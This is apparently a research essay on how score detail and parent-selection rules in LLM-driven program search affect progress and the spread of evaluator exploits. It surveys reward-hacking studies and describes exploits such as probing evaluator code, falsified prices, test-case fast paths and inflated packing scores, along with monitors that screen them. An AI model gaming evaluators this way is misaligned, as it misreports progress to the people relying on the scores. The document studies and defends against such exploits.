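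Language models may drift less usefully than random mutation. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a search for a better proven bound on the Korenblum constant, a number from complex analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the proposals, and ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, ran the search. Of 103 programs, 88 scored exactly the starting value of 0.3554, 15 failed, and none did better. The proposals were the starting program with cosmetic edits, and none attempted a structural change to the proof. This was only one run, but it shows that many programs can tie without any of them containing partial progress, and that a search can stay on a plateau even when the evaluator returns an exact number.

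A search can also keep partial steps without giving them a number. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because they saw no clear way to score an unfinished proof richly enough. *VERITAS* (2026) avoids this problem by using information that Lean already returns. If a candidate proof runs without error but leaves a goal unproved, the system stores the checked partial proof with that goal and continues from there. The finished proof still passes or fails, but the search no longer has to find every step at once.

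### The flag problem in software testing

Software testers had the same problem well before language models wrote programs. In *search-based software testing*, an algorithm searches for inputs that make a program run a particular piece of code, often to find bugs. For example, the code might run only if `x == 4821`. If the score shows only whether the condition was true, 5,000 and 4,822 get the same score, and the search can find the right value only by chance.

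The standard remedy is *branch distance*, which measures how close a condition came to being true. For `x == 4821` it is the absolute difference between the two sides, so 5,000 scores 179, 4,822 scores 1, and the search can move toward zero. *SHIFT* (2026) gives the usual formulas and pairs them with an *approach level*, which depends on how many nested conditions the input has yet to pass before reaching the target. Together they give the search credit for each condition passed and for progress within the current one.

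The remedy fails if the programmer has already reduced the comparison to true or false:

```
flag = (x == 4821)
if flag:
    target()
```

The search now receives only the flag, so the distance has two values again. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) calls this the *flag problem* and describes how testers rewrite code to restore the lost information. For example, a test for whether a string equals "Hello" can be replaced with a count of the characters to insert, delete or change to get "Hello". "Jello" then scores 1 and "Help" scores 2, whereas the original test returned false for both.

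The problem persists in practice. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a replication study, traces most plateaus in its test searches to true/false flags and checks for missing values.

Georgiev and colleagues found something similar when they used AlphaEvolve to arrange cylinders so that they all touched one another. A continuous score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of the cylinders that touched, though they claim this advantage only for some problems.

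This evidence supports the part of the model about speed, but we can infer little from it about exploits. A tester wants to reach the target code, so an input that reaches it has succeeded by definition. In program search, the same gradient would lead just as efficiently to a loophole if the score rose toward it.

### Similar races in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers a closer test because it trains models to earn reward, and they sometimes find exploits. But a successful exploit changes the model's weights and makes further exploits more likely, while the proposer in most program searches stays fixed.

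*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares two rewards for coding tasks. One is given only for passing every test, and the other is based on the share of tests passed. The graded reward did not delay the first exploit. Exploits became widespread slightly later under the graded reward, but the delay was not statistically significant. By the end of training, exploits were about equally common under both rewards.

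This matches the model's prediction for a one-edit exploit, whose discovery doesn't depend on partial credit. The paper's explanation for the small delay also resembles the race. Partial credit raised the average reward, so the first 50 exploits stood out less from other attempts and training reinforced them less. Still, the effect is uncertain and much smaller than the jump from 9% to 77% in the worked example.

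Other training results fit the idea of a race, though they don't test score detail. In *SimHack* (2026), models began exploiting earlier when trained on easy problems before hard ones than when trained in many other orders. The paper suggests that correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so they compete weakly with any exploit the model has already found. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating began when true performance levelled off in two models and when it fell in two others. That timing is ambiguous, since stalled progress could encourage cheating or cheating could displace progress.

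The chance of finding the exploit on a single attempt also matters, and designers can lower it directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted a file containing the answers to a word game and varied how hard it was to reach across six levels. The average rate of cheating fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the five models each cheated in all 30 attempts when the file was in plain view, and did not cheat at all when it was even slightly harder to reach.

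## How does the selection rule treat an exploit's score?

Once the proposer has written an exploit, the selection rule determines how many later proposals build on it. Rules that use exact scores select an exploit as a parent more often the further ahead it is. Rules that use ranks ignore the size of its lead, so they defend well against an exploit with an enormous score but poorly against one that is only slightly ahead.

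### Five rules and one population

Suppose a search has stored nine genuine programs that each score 1 and one exploit that scores 5. The table gives the exploit's chance of becoming the next parent under five selection rules, and how that chance changes if the exploit scores 2 or 50 instead. *sᵢ* is the score of program *i*, and each sum runs over all ten programs.

| Rule | Chance that program *i* is the parent | Exploit at 2 | Exploit at 5 | Exploit at 50 |
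|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-proportional | *sᵢ* / Σ*sⱼ* | 18% | 36% | 85% |
| Softmax, temperature *T* = 1 | exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σexp(*sⱼ*/*T*) | 23% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Linear rank | *wᵢ* / Σ*wⱼ*, with *w* from 10 (best) to 1 (worst) | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Threshold at 1 | equal for every program that passes, otherwise 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Keep the better | 1 for the highest score so far, otherwise 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

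Softmax favours high scores more strongly at lower temperatures. Under linear rank, tied programs each get the average of their weights. Gallego's search uses the keep-the-better rule.

A fivefold lead is realistic. The scheduling exploit that Oved and colleagues found scored about 4.8 times as much as the best valid program.

Suppose one of the nine genuine programs improves its score from 1 to 1.1. Proportional selection then draws the exploit 4.5 times as often as the improved program, and softmax draws it 49 times as often. Linear rank draws the exploit 10 times for every 9 times it draws the improved program. The threshold rule draws the two equally often, but it also draws the improved program no more often than the eight that didn't improve. Keep-the-better never adopts the improvement, because no program that scores below 5 can replace the exploit.

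The threshold rule favors the exploit this little only because every program passes. With the threshold at 1.05, the exploit and the improved program each get half the draws. With it at 2, only the exploit passes, so it gets every draw. Depending on where the designer sets the threshold, selecting on a pass/fail signal can favor the exploit the least of the five rules or as much as keep-the-better does.

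Ranking also amplifies small leads, a drawback the table only partly shows. An exploit that scores exactly twice as much as the others gets 18% of the draws under both proportional selection and linear rank. Ranking reduces the exploit's share if its lead is larger than that and increases it if the lead is smaller. An exploit that scores 1.01 times as much as the others would get 10% of the draws under proportional selection but still 18% under linear rank. Much test-case overfitting produces leads this small.

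### FunSearch draws groups of programs

FunSearch applies softmax to groups of programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues group programs that have identical signatures, where a signature is the list of a program's scores on every input. FunSearch first draws a group by softmax on the group's overall score, then draws a program from that group, favouring shorter code.

The temperature depends on *n*, the number of programs on the island:

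*T* = 0.1 × (1 − (*n* mod 30,000) / 30,000)

It starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island fills, and jumps back to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs.

Even a temperature of 0.1 strongly favors higher scores. One of the bin-packing searches used 20 training lists, so if the overall score is the mean, saving one bin on one list raises it by 0.05 and multiplies a group's odds by about 1.6. Saving one bin on every list multiplies them by about 22,000. A program like E from the packing example, which leaves out the biggest items and saves dozens of bins, would be selected in almost every draw on its island.

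Grouping limits the effect of copies. Seventy programs that use the same exploit and get the same scores form one group, which gets no more draws than a single program would. Under ordinary softmax, seventy copies would get seventy times the weight of one. But the preference for short code may help exploits, because skipping work often takes less code than doing it. The exploit in the KV-cache search, for example, was a deletion.

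The effect of binned scores on these groups would depend on where the designer rounds. Rounding the score on each list before grouping merges programs that used to have different signatures. The packing programs A, B and C, for instance, would fall into one group, and FunSearch would choose among them by length instead of by how well they pack.

This kind of rounding can even increase an exploit's share of the draws. Suppose the nine genuine programs in the table have the same average score but nine different signatures. At a temperature of 1, the exploit gets 86% of the draws. If rounding gives them all the same signature, the nine programs form one group instead of nine, and the exploit's share rises to 98%.

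Rounding only the overall score keeps the groups separate and makes tied groups equally likely to be selected. This preserves more variety but still hides most one-bin gains, whether or not they are genuine.

FunSearch had a safeguard in choosing the final program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues picked the best bin-packing rules by their scores on 20 separate validation lists, which had 250 items each instead of the training lists' 120. A program tuned to the training lists could become a parent many times and still not be chosen at the end, though a program like E would be.

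Other searches, including *Meta-Reflective Evolution*, also use the scores on individual cases. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) compares four parent-selection rules in one OpenEvolve codebase, with the same model, data split and budget of 100 rounds. One rule draws from programs that no other program beats on every case, in proportion to how many cases each one wins. Under this rule, an overfitted program that wins 3 of 20 cases gets roughly 15% of the draws, however large its margin. A program that exploits an evaluator defect to get the best score on every case gets all the draws.

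### ShinkaEvolve limits the leader's advantage

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes two ways to choose parents. The first uses ranks. The program in place *r* gets a weight of *r*^(−α), so α = 0 makes all programs equally likely and a very large α always picks the best. In the ten-program population, the top-ranked exploit gets 34% of the draws when α is 1 and 65% when α is 2, whatever its score. A rank-based rule can therefore favour the leader more strongly than proportional selection.

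The second way multiplies two numbers:

weight = σ(λ × (score − median score)) × 1 / (1 + number of children)

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at *x* = 0, and λ sets how steeply it rises. A program with the median score therefore starts at one half, and no program can start above 1. In the ten-program population, the exploit gets at most 18% of the draws, even if it scores a billion. Near the median, the rule still responds to small differences in score, which a pass/fail signal would not show.

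The second factor halves a program's weight after its first child. This restrains an exploit less than it seems to, because each child starts with its own full weight. ShinkaEvolve also checks for near-copies by comparing new code with the code already on the island, and a language model can judge whether a similar program is really new. A substantially rewritten program could pass this check with the same exploit.

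Lange and colleagues compared the second, weighted rule with always choosing the best program and with always returning to the initial one. On circle packing, always choosing the best program made fast progress early but then stalled, while the weighted rule kept improving and finished ahead. A strong preference for the best program can therefore slow a search even without an exploit. The comparison did not include the rank-based rule, so it doesn't show what a search gains or loses by ignoring how far apart scores are.

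### How an exploit takes over

These rules differ more over several generations than in a single draw, because an exploit's children can become parents too. Suppose each generation replaces the whole population, every child keeps its parent's score, and a tenth of the programs start with the exploit, which scores 5. Under proportional selection, the exploit's share rises from 10% to 36%, 74% and then 93% over three generations. Under linear rank selection in a large population, it rises to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and then 97% over five. Under softmax selection at a temperature of 1, it passes 90% within two generations. If every program passes a threshold, the share changes only by chance.

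Ranking delays the takeover in this model but doesn't prevent it, though it could if the proposer often broke the exploit while editing. Under proportional selection, a rare exploit that scores 5 gets about five times the average number of children, so it spreads if more than a fifth of them keep it. Under linear ranking, the best program gets at most twice the average, so more than half of its children must keep the exploit for it to spread.

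By the same calculation, small genuine improvements spread more easily under ranking than under proportional selection. A rare program scoring 1.1 gets 1.1 times the average number of children under proportional selection, so it spreads only if about 91% of them keep the gain. Under linear ranking, just over half need to keep it. Most real searches store good programs for many rounds, which makes these thresholds less strict but also gives an exploit more time to spread.

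The worst scheduling run, in which the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, looks like such a takeover. Most of these programs probably inherited the exploit, rather than the proposer reinventing it each time. The evidence is a pool of 8,000 programs that Oved and colleagues drew without showing the model any earlier ones. EvoX's advantage over this pool was 4% both before and after their audit, which suggests that no exploit had set the pool's best score.

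The exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive in the three runs that ended on it. The researchers could not fall back on the best program that placed all 300 transactions, as they could for the other runs, so they dropped these three from the comparison.

None of the three cases used EvoX, which changes its own selection rule as it runs. This is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because if the three methods were equally prone to the exploit, there would still be about a 29% chance that none of the cases used EvoX.

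Separate islands slow a takeover at first. In FunSearch, an exploit stays on its own island until the next reset. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five of its ten islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. If the exploit outscores every genuine program, the number of islands that hold it roughly doubles at each reset. Once five islands hold it, the next reset copies it to the other five. Resets depend only on the order of the islands' best scores, so a smaller lead would not slow the spread.

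### What a search loses by using only ranks

Rank-based selection depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling positive scores, squaring them or taking their logarithms has no effect. Raising an exploit's score from 5 to 5 billion therefore doesn't make it more likely to be selected unless its rank also rises. Proportional selection and softmax also depend on the size of the scores, which is why a softmax temperature that suits one task can favor high scores far too strongly in another.

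Ignoring the distances between scores slows the search by an amount that depends on how much information they carry. Computer scientists measure the slowdown with puzzles in which an algorithm must find a hidden string of *n* bits from the scores of its guesses. In one, OneMax, the score is the number of correct bits. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), the best algorithm for OneMax needs on the order of *n*/log *n* guesses whether it sees exact scores or only ranks, though the constants may differ.

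In the BinaryValue puzzle, an algorithm needs far more guesses if it sees only ranks instead of exact scores. The goal is to find a hidden string of *n* bits, where the first bit is worth 1 point if correct, the second 2, the third 4 and so on. With exact scores, one guess is enough to work out the string, because the score written in binary shows which bits were correct. With ranks alone, any algorithm needs more than *n* − 1 guesses. For 1,000 bits, that is about a thousand evaluations, compared with two for exact scores (one guess and then the answer).

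A third puzzle, LeadingOnes, is closer to the discoveries in the previous section that take several edits in a fixed order. Its score is the number of correct bits before the first mistake. *Black-Box Complexity* (2012) proves that a search using only ranks can solve it in *O*(*n* log *n* / log log *n*) guesses. Ranks preserve the order of the partial steps, so the search can still complete them one at a time.

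A search that sees only ranks needs many comparisons to tune continuous values. Suppose a program has ten constants. After *k* comparisons, each of which shows only which of two programs is better, a search can tell apart at most 2ᵏ possibilities. One more decimal digit in all ten constants multiplies the possibilities by 10¹⁰, so it requires at least 33 more comparisons on average. If the score were a quadratic function of the constants, 66 well-chosen exact scores would determine the function, and the search could calculate the best values.

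Teytaud and co-authors proved general lower bounds on how fast comparison-based and rank-based searches can converge on continuous problems. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) applies the idea to discrete problems but identifies none where those bounds are stronger than the ones obtained by counting the possible answers.

These bounds describe the best possible algorithm for each kind of feedback. An ordinary evolutionary search may lose nothing by seeing ranks instead of scores, because many common methods already use only the order of the scores. The bounds also apply equally to genuine tuning and to overfitting constants to twenty particular packing lists. Ranks would slow both, and the theory gives no reason to expect them to slow the overfitting more.

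### Barring exploits from becoming parents

A search can also stop an exploit from spreading by checking each program before it can become a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that does this. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or games the evaluator. If the agent flags the program as gaming the evaluator, Vesper excludes it from the parent pool, whatever its score.

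Without this check, Vesper's selection rule would favour a high-scoring exploit. The rule draws the parent from the top 20% of programs with probability 0.7 and from the rest with probability 0.3. Each island holds at most five programs, so the top 20% of a full island is one program. An exploit with the highest score would get 70% of the draws on its island, and Vesper would also copy it to neighbouring islands.

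The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the radii and the best earlier results were about 2.635. With OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex as the proposer, the highest raw score exceeded 10 billion with the check off and was 2.63599 with it on. The second agent flagged 7.8% of programs in one set-up and 16.6% in another, where the proposer could also look up the history of earlier attempts. It flagged no programs from the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini.

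However, the check did not clearly improve the genuine results. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped gpt-5.2-codex, but their table does not support this. Without access to the history, the best valid score was 2.63599 whether the check was on or off. With access, the best valid score was lower when the check was on (2.63110) than when it was off (2.63599).

One explanation is that the searches found the genuine solution too early for the exploits to do much harm. A gpt-5.2-codex search reached AlphaEvolve's level after about 3.9 million of its 40 million tokens. The check also used part of the budget, which cut the average number of programs from 452 to 338 in the set-up without the history. With only two runs for each set-up, small differences could also be due to chance. A task on which genuine progress takes longer would better test whether exploits in the parent pool hold back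 a search.

### When a high score is a warning

In the runs without the check, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best result. They could do this because the evaluator had returned exact scores, whereas ranks alone would not have shown which programs scored above 3.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, used the same kind of cutoff on the Cloudcast data-transfer task, where the score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). They read the programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash had written and found that some searched the running code for the evaluator's functions. These programs tried different plans on the evaluator and returned the one that scored best, instead of working out a plan from the information provided.

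Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, a cost of about $99, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than $66. The researchers therefore removed every result above 0.015, but only after the searches had finished, so the cutoff did not keep the exploits from becoming parents.

Ranking can favour an exploit with a modest lead. One of the same study's rules for choosing parents draws programs in proportion to score, and another gives each place half the weight of the place above. Populations hold up to 15 programs, so if fourteen score 0.010 and an exploit scores 0.015, the exploit would get about 10% of the draws under the proportional rule and 50% under the rank-based one. Sakarvadia and colleagues ran both rules on Cloudcast, but they describe the exploits for the task as a whole and do not count them for each rule.

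Designers can select by rank or bin and still keep the warning if they log the exact scores for a later audit. Wide bins can preserve the warning even without the log. With bins 0.005 wide, for example, the Cloudcast exploits would still land in a higher bin than any genuine program.

Setting a cutoff requires knowing roughly the best score a genuine program can reach. A cutoff 50% above that score would also reject a real breakthrough that cut the cost by more than a third, and it would miss exploits with small leads. In the audit by Oved and colleagues, the falsely priced Cloudcast plan that topped EvoX's runs raised the best result by only about 3%, too little for such a cutoff to catch.

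## What do language models do with scores in their prompts?

Language models respond to both the order of the programs in a prompt and the scores shown beside them. They often write better programs when the feedback is more detailed, though the size of the improvement depends on the model and the task. The experiments that vary this detail measure performance and don't count exploits, so they provide little evidence on whether a detailed prompt leads a search to exploits sooner.

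Score detail in the prompt may affect exploit discovery because the language model proposing programs can read a score, guess what raised it, and write a new program based on that guess. A selection rule can only choose among programs that already exist.

### The same two programs in three prompts

Programs B and C from the packing example use 209 and 208 bins. A prompt in FunSearch's style would show them like this:

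```
def priority_v0(item, bins):
    ...            # program B's code
def priority_v1(item, bins):
    ...            # program C's code
def priority_v2(item, bins):
```

The version numbers give the rank and nothing else. The prompt would look the same if C had used only 160 bins. A prompt in AlphaEvolve's style includes the numbers:

```
Program B     score: -209
    ...
Program C     score: -208
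    ...
Suggest a change that raises the score.
```

Now the proposer can see that C's lead is tiny, which might favour a small refinement over a rewrite. A prompt could also break the total down by packing list:

```
            Total    List 1    List 2    List 3    ...    List 20
Program B    -209       -10       -11       -12    ...        -10
Program C    -208       -10       -11       -11    ...        -10
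```

C saved its bin on list 3. The totals alone don't show whether C improved on one list or improved on several and got worse on others. With the breakdown, the proposer can look for what is unusual about list 3. That could lead to a better rule for all lists of that kind, or to a branch that recognises only list 3. Gallego's prompts had this form, and Opus described its fast path as covering "the benchmark case".

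A breakdown can also help a proposer work out what the evaluator fails to check, although a single number is often enough. Program E leaves out the biggest items and still gets a valid score, so a proposer could find that defect from a pass/fail validity check alone. Cloudcast's pricing fault would be harder to infer from a total, because a lower bill could have many causes. An itemised bill would show the simulator charging exactly the prices the program submitted.

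Systems differ widely in how much they show the model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text one evaluation generates in each system's largest setting. The estimates are about 2,000 tokens for OPRO, a 2023 method for improving prompts, 22,000 for AlphaEvolve, and 10 million for the paper's own system, which evolves the code around a language model. No prompt could hold 10 million tokens, so the system's proposer is a coding agent that searches a directory of past programs, scores and logs. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

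### Numbers that don't register

A number in a prompt is useful only if the model interprets it correctly. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that a model might not meaningfully distinguish a score of 1e-7 from one of 1e-8, although the first is ten times as large. It advises rescaling scores to a more readable range, such as 0 to 100. Multiplying these two scores by a billion would give 100 and 10.

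Rescaling adds no information because it preserves the order and the ratio. The advice makes sense only if the way a number is written affects how a model uses it. The guide gives no measurements, but an older experiment offers some support.

In *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies*, Lange, Tian and Tang (2024) built EvoLLM, in which a language model reads earlier attempts at a numerical problem and proposes where to search next. They found that a long decimal splits into many tokens, and that two decimals of similar size may split into different numbers of tokens, which makes a trend hard to follow. Most common tokenizers represent an integer up to 1,000 as a single token, so the researchers converted each coordinate of a candidate solution into an integer and tried 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels. On a simple bowl-shaped function, results improved up to 1,000 levels and got worse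 at 10,000, but a harder function showed no clear trend.

Those levels applied to the candidate solutions, not to their scores. But if long numbers are hard for a model to read in solutions, they are probably also hard to read in scores, so extra digits could make a score less useful.

Formatting can also round scores by accident. A prompt that prints two decimal places shows both of Google's example scores as 0.00, while the selection rule still uses the unrounded scores, which differ tenfold. A designer who only wants to help the proposer can rescale a copy of the score for the prompt, since rescaling the original could make softmax selection favour the leader more strongly.

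### Keeping the order and hiding the numbers

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test of score detail in prompts. It introduced OPRO, which searches for an instruction that helps a model answer questions correctly. OPRO's prompt lists the 20 best instructions so far, from worst to best, with the accuracy of each on a set of training questions. In the paper's sample prompt, "Let's figure it out!" has a score of 61 and "Let's solve the problem." has 63.

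They compared three displays:

- accuracy rounded to a whole percentage, which gives 100 levels
- accuracy sorted into 20 levels
- no accuracy at all, with the instructions still in ascending order

They ran each version three times on grade-school mathematics problems and on a task about sports. They concluded that showing the scores helped the model judge how much the earlier instructions differed in quality, and so write better ones. They didn't discuss the effects of 20 and 100 levels separately.

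This test is valuable because it changed how the scores were presented and left the ordering alone, while most other comparisons change several things at once. But it tested only mild rounding. The mathematics score came from about 260 problems, so a whole percentage point already covers two or three of them, and one of the 20 levels covers about 13. OPRO's gains were often large enough to show after rounding. In one mathematics run, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 59.8%, 64.0%, 67.0% and 70.1%. Rounding to the nearest five points gives 55, 60, 65, 65 and 70, which hides only one of the four gains. The test also included nothing between 20 levels and order alone, such as a pass/fail display.

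Listing instructions from worst to best also worked better than the reverse or a random order. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model imitates whatever comes last in the prompt. If so, hiding the scores gives limited protection against an exploit that outscores everything else, because the exploit would still come last, where the model is most likely to copy it. The same would apply to an exploit in the v1 position of a FunSearch prompt.

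Results were more mixed when Lange and colleagues removed the scores from EvoLLM's prompts. They tested GPT-4 and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on two mathematical functions, with five runs for each setting. GPT-4 did worse without the scores, but they did not find the same for PaLM 2, and they concluded that models can differ in how they use scores. Putting the earlier attempts in random order substantially reduced performance, so the models seem to have relied more consistently on order than on scores.

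These models are long out of date, but more recent work also finds large differences between models. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including online bin packing. Models that solved the problems about equally well without a search often got very different results with one. The best ones made frequent small improvements and stayed close to programs that already worked well. Such a model would seem to have the most to gain from scores that show small differences. It might also be the quickest to tune a program to its test cases, though the paper measured neither effect.

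### Following a trend or solving for the answer

Exact scores can contain much more information than a model uses. In another 2023 experiment, Yang and colleagues asked models to fit a straight line to 50 data points. The prompt showed up to 20 earlier guesses at the slope and intercept, each with its error, but not the data or the formula for the error.

GPT-4 could follow a trend. If the error fell as the guess moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models to try (8, 4). Ranks alone would be enough for that step, because they also show that the error is falling.

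GPT-4 could have taken a much larger step, because the error is a quadratic function of two constants and six well-chosen exact error values are enough to calculate the answer. A solver that did this would need about the same number of guesses however far away the answer was. GPT-4 needed an average of 4 rounds when the answer was (15, 14), inside the range of its starting guesses, and about 50 when it was (36, −1). It seems to have used the error values mainly to choose a direction.

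This suggests that experiments on older models understate how much exact scores could help a search today. A proposer that can run code, such as the agent in Meta-Harness, could fit a curve to the scores in its logs and calculate the best constants directly. It could just as easily calculate constants that work only on the test cases.

### Showing more than the total

Recent experiments mostly add information to a score rather than remove digits from it. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a search to improve a prompt for analysing facility-support messages. They compared an evaluator that returned only a total score with one that also returned a sub-score for each aspect of the answer.

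The search reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 rollouts (trials of a candidate) when it used sub-scores, compared with about 600 when it used only the total. On a separate test, the final prompts scored 86.32 with sub-scores and 82.5 with the total alone, so at least some of the advantage carried over to new cases.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the proposer, which could use the sub-scores to identify weak aspects and revise them. Their selection rule may also have contributed, because it can keep any candidate that is best on at least one sub-score, even if its total is mediocre. Returning sub-scores can therefore change which candidates survive as well as what the prompt contains. Unless these two effects worked against each other, the sixfold difference is an upper estimate of the effect of showing sub-scores in the prompt.

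Two further comparisons added diagnostic messages. When packing 26 circles into a square, the search with diagnostics reached the best score, and the search with only a total reached 94% of it. The diagnostics included the circles' positions, the overlaps between them and a picture of the packing. When the diagnostics showed that the radii had collapsed, which a more precise total would not have revealed, the proposer switched to linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints.

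For GPU kernels, the extra information included compiler errors and the difference between actual and expected outputs. About 32% of kernels became at least 10% faster with it, compared with 13% without it. These large effects come from explanations of what went wrong, not from a finer score.

### Summaries and full logs

Meta-Harness makes a similar comparison with far more text. Lee and colleagues searched for code that helps a model classify texts, such as descriptions of symptoms or criminal cases. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.6, always received the earlier code and scores. In one version it also received summaries written by a language model, and in another it could read the full *traces*, which record the prompts, outputs and intermediate steps of each run.

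*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) reports the same three conditions for a search that balances accuracy against safety and token use. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| What the proposer saw | Lee and colleagues: median | Lee and colleagues: best | Mukherjee and Tanjim: best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| Full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 |

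Full traces improved the best result by about 16 points in both cases, while summaries did not. Mukherjee and Tanjim suggest that a summary hides which step caused a failure, so the proposer rewrites too much and breaks things that worked.

The agreement between MoMHa and Meta-Harness is weaker evidence than it looks. MoMHa builds on Meta-Harness, and their figures are so close that treating them as independent results would be unwise. MoMHa's figures also cover only text classification, and they are hard to reconcile with the 73% average accuracy that Mukherjee and Tanjim report for their finished system in that domain.

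In their broader comparison, traces gave almost no benefit. Across ten domains, the search averaged 0.611 with traces and 0.604 with only a single combined reward. On the seven domains that tested ability, such as mathematics and coding, both versions averaged 0.539. The whole difference came from three safety domains, where the model had to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The search averaged 0.781 on these with traces and 0.754 without. This comparison is the better guide to how much detail matters in general, and it suggests that the 16-point gain is unusual.

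Besides adding detail to a score, traces can contain the test questions. MoMHa's proposer can even open the file with the 50 examples that the search uses for scoring. Rounding the scores does little to prevent overfitting if the proposer can read the test examples and their answers.

### Did the extra detail lead to exploits?

Some of the score gains in these experiments could come from exploits. The held-out results are the best evidence of real progress. Sub-scores led to a better final test result in optimize_anything, and the code found by Meta-Harness averaged 48.6% on held-out texts, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed alternative. The reported results only partly rule out exploits, however, because a search can make real progress and overfit at the same time.

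OPRO's instructions mostly beat human-written ones on new questions, but their accuracy was often 5 to 20 percentage points higher on the training questions than on the test questions. Yang and colleagues report this gap for their instructions overall, not for each way of displaying the scores, so we can't tell whether it shrank when they hid the numbers. A smaller gap would have been direct evidence that less detail reduces overfitting.

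In the kernel results from Agrawal and colleagues, the mean speedup with diagnostics was 4.11 times, but only about a third of the kernels were at least 10% faster than the originals. The percentages match 10 of the 31 kernels in their main experiment, and those 10 must have averaged a speedup of more than 10 times to bring the mean that high. Some of PyTorch's standard operations may have left that much room for improvement. But one kernel in Gallego's audit had a speedup of this size and failed its held-out test, so these kernels would need a similar check to confirm that the whole gain is genuine.

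Agrawal and colleagues also ran the same system on Cloudcast, with feedback that included a cost breakdown. They describe the winning program as a real routing method that accounts for each cloud provider's charges. So a cost breakdown does not always lead a search to falsify prices, even though it would make that exploit easier to find. But one search can't show how often the exploit would appear with or without the breakdown.

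Lee and colleagues argue that coding models tend to write coherent algorithms instead of brittle, hard-coded answers, which steers a search towards programs that work more widely. Their held-out results are consistent with this, but coherence may not be enough, since Gallego's sumcheck kernel was also a coherent program.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

One older experiment measured a gap that developed between scores and real quality within a prompt, though it didn't vary how detailed the scores were. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model act as both an author who rewrote college application essays and a judge who graded them. The judge gave written advice and scores from 1 to 10, both overall and for qualities such as grammar, depth and style. The author used this feedback to revise the essay, and the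 cycle ran five times.

The experiment started from 23 human-written essays. Trained annotators also graded every version, using the same rubric and without seeing the earlier ones. When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar. Pan and colleagues call this divergence *in-context reward hacking* because the model's weights never change and the gap comes entirely from what accumulates in the prompt.

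They traced part of the problem to the history that the author and judge shared. Each saw either one or three previous rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

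A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay alone, gave scores close to the human ones. But the author never received this copy's scores and so never tried to raise them. A judge with no memory could still be unsafe to use in a search, because it could have weaknesses that an author would find when trying to raise its scores.

Pan and colleagues also discuss two related papers from the same year. In one, Alexander Pan and others found that a model rewriting tweets to attract more engagement also made them more toxic. In the other, Wenda Xu and others found that a model's scores for its own work became more inflated as it kept revising. Both results support the general pattern, but the researchers measured quality mostly with simulated people or automatic metrics.

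The essay experiment can't show what the numerical scores contributed, because the author always received advice as well. In a sample GPT-3.5 run, the judge wrote that the essay would have more depth if it explored how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership style. The author added two general sentences about this, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. The essay barely changed in the next round, but its depth score fell to 8 and its detail score fell from 9 to 7. The scores were noisy, and the advice was specific enough that the author could have followed it with rounded scores or none.

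## How much can each score reveal about the test cases?

A score with N possible values can reveal at most log₂(N) bits about the test cases, which is one bit for pass/fail and up to 64 bits for an ordinary floating-point number. The total number of bits revealed over a whole search limits how far a program's score can rise above what the same evaluator would give it on new cases. This limit is much tighter for coarse feedback, but it applies only to overfitting to the test cases.

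### Counting the bits

A binned score with *b* levels reveals at most log₂ *b* bits, or about 4.3 bits for 20 levels. A new program can take any of *n* + 1 places among *n* stored programs, so its rank reveals at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits, or about 5.4 bits for 40 stored programs.

A score that gives the share of 100 test cases passed has only 101 possible values, so it can reveal at most 6.7 bits, even if the prompt shows it to fifteen decimal places. Rounding it to a whole percentage removes no information. A running time can take far more values, so rounding it removes much more.

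All these figures are maximums. An "improved or not" signal that is "no" 95% of the time carries only about 0.29 bits per proposal on average.

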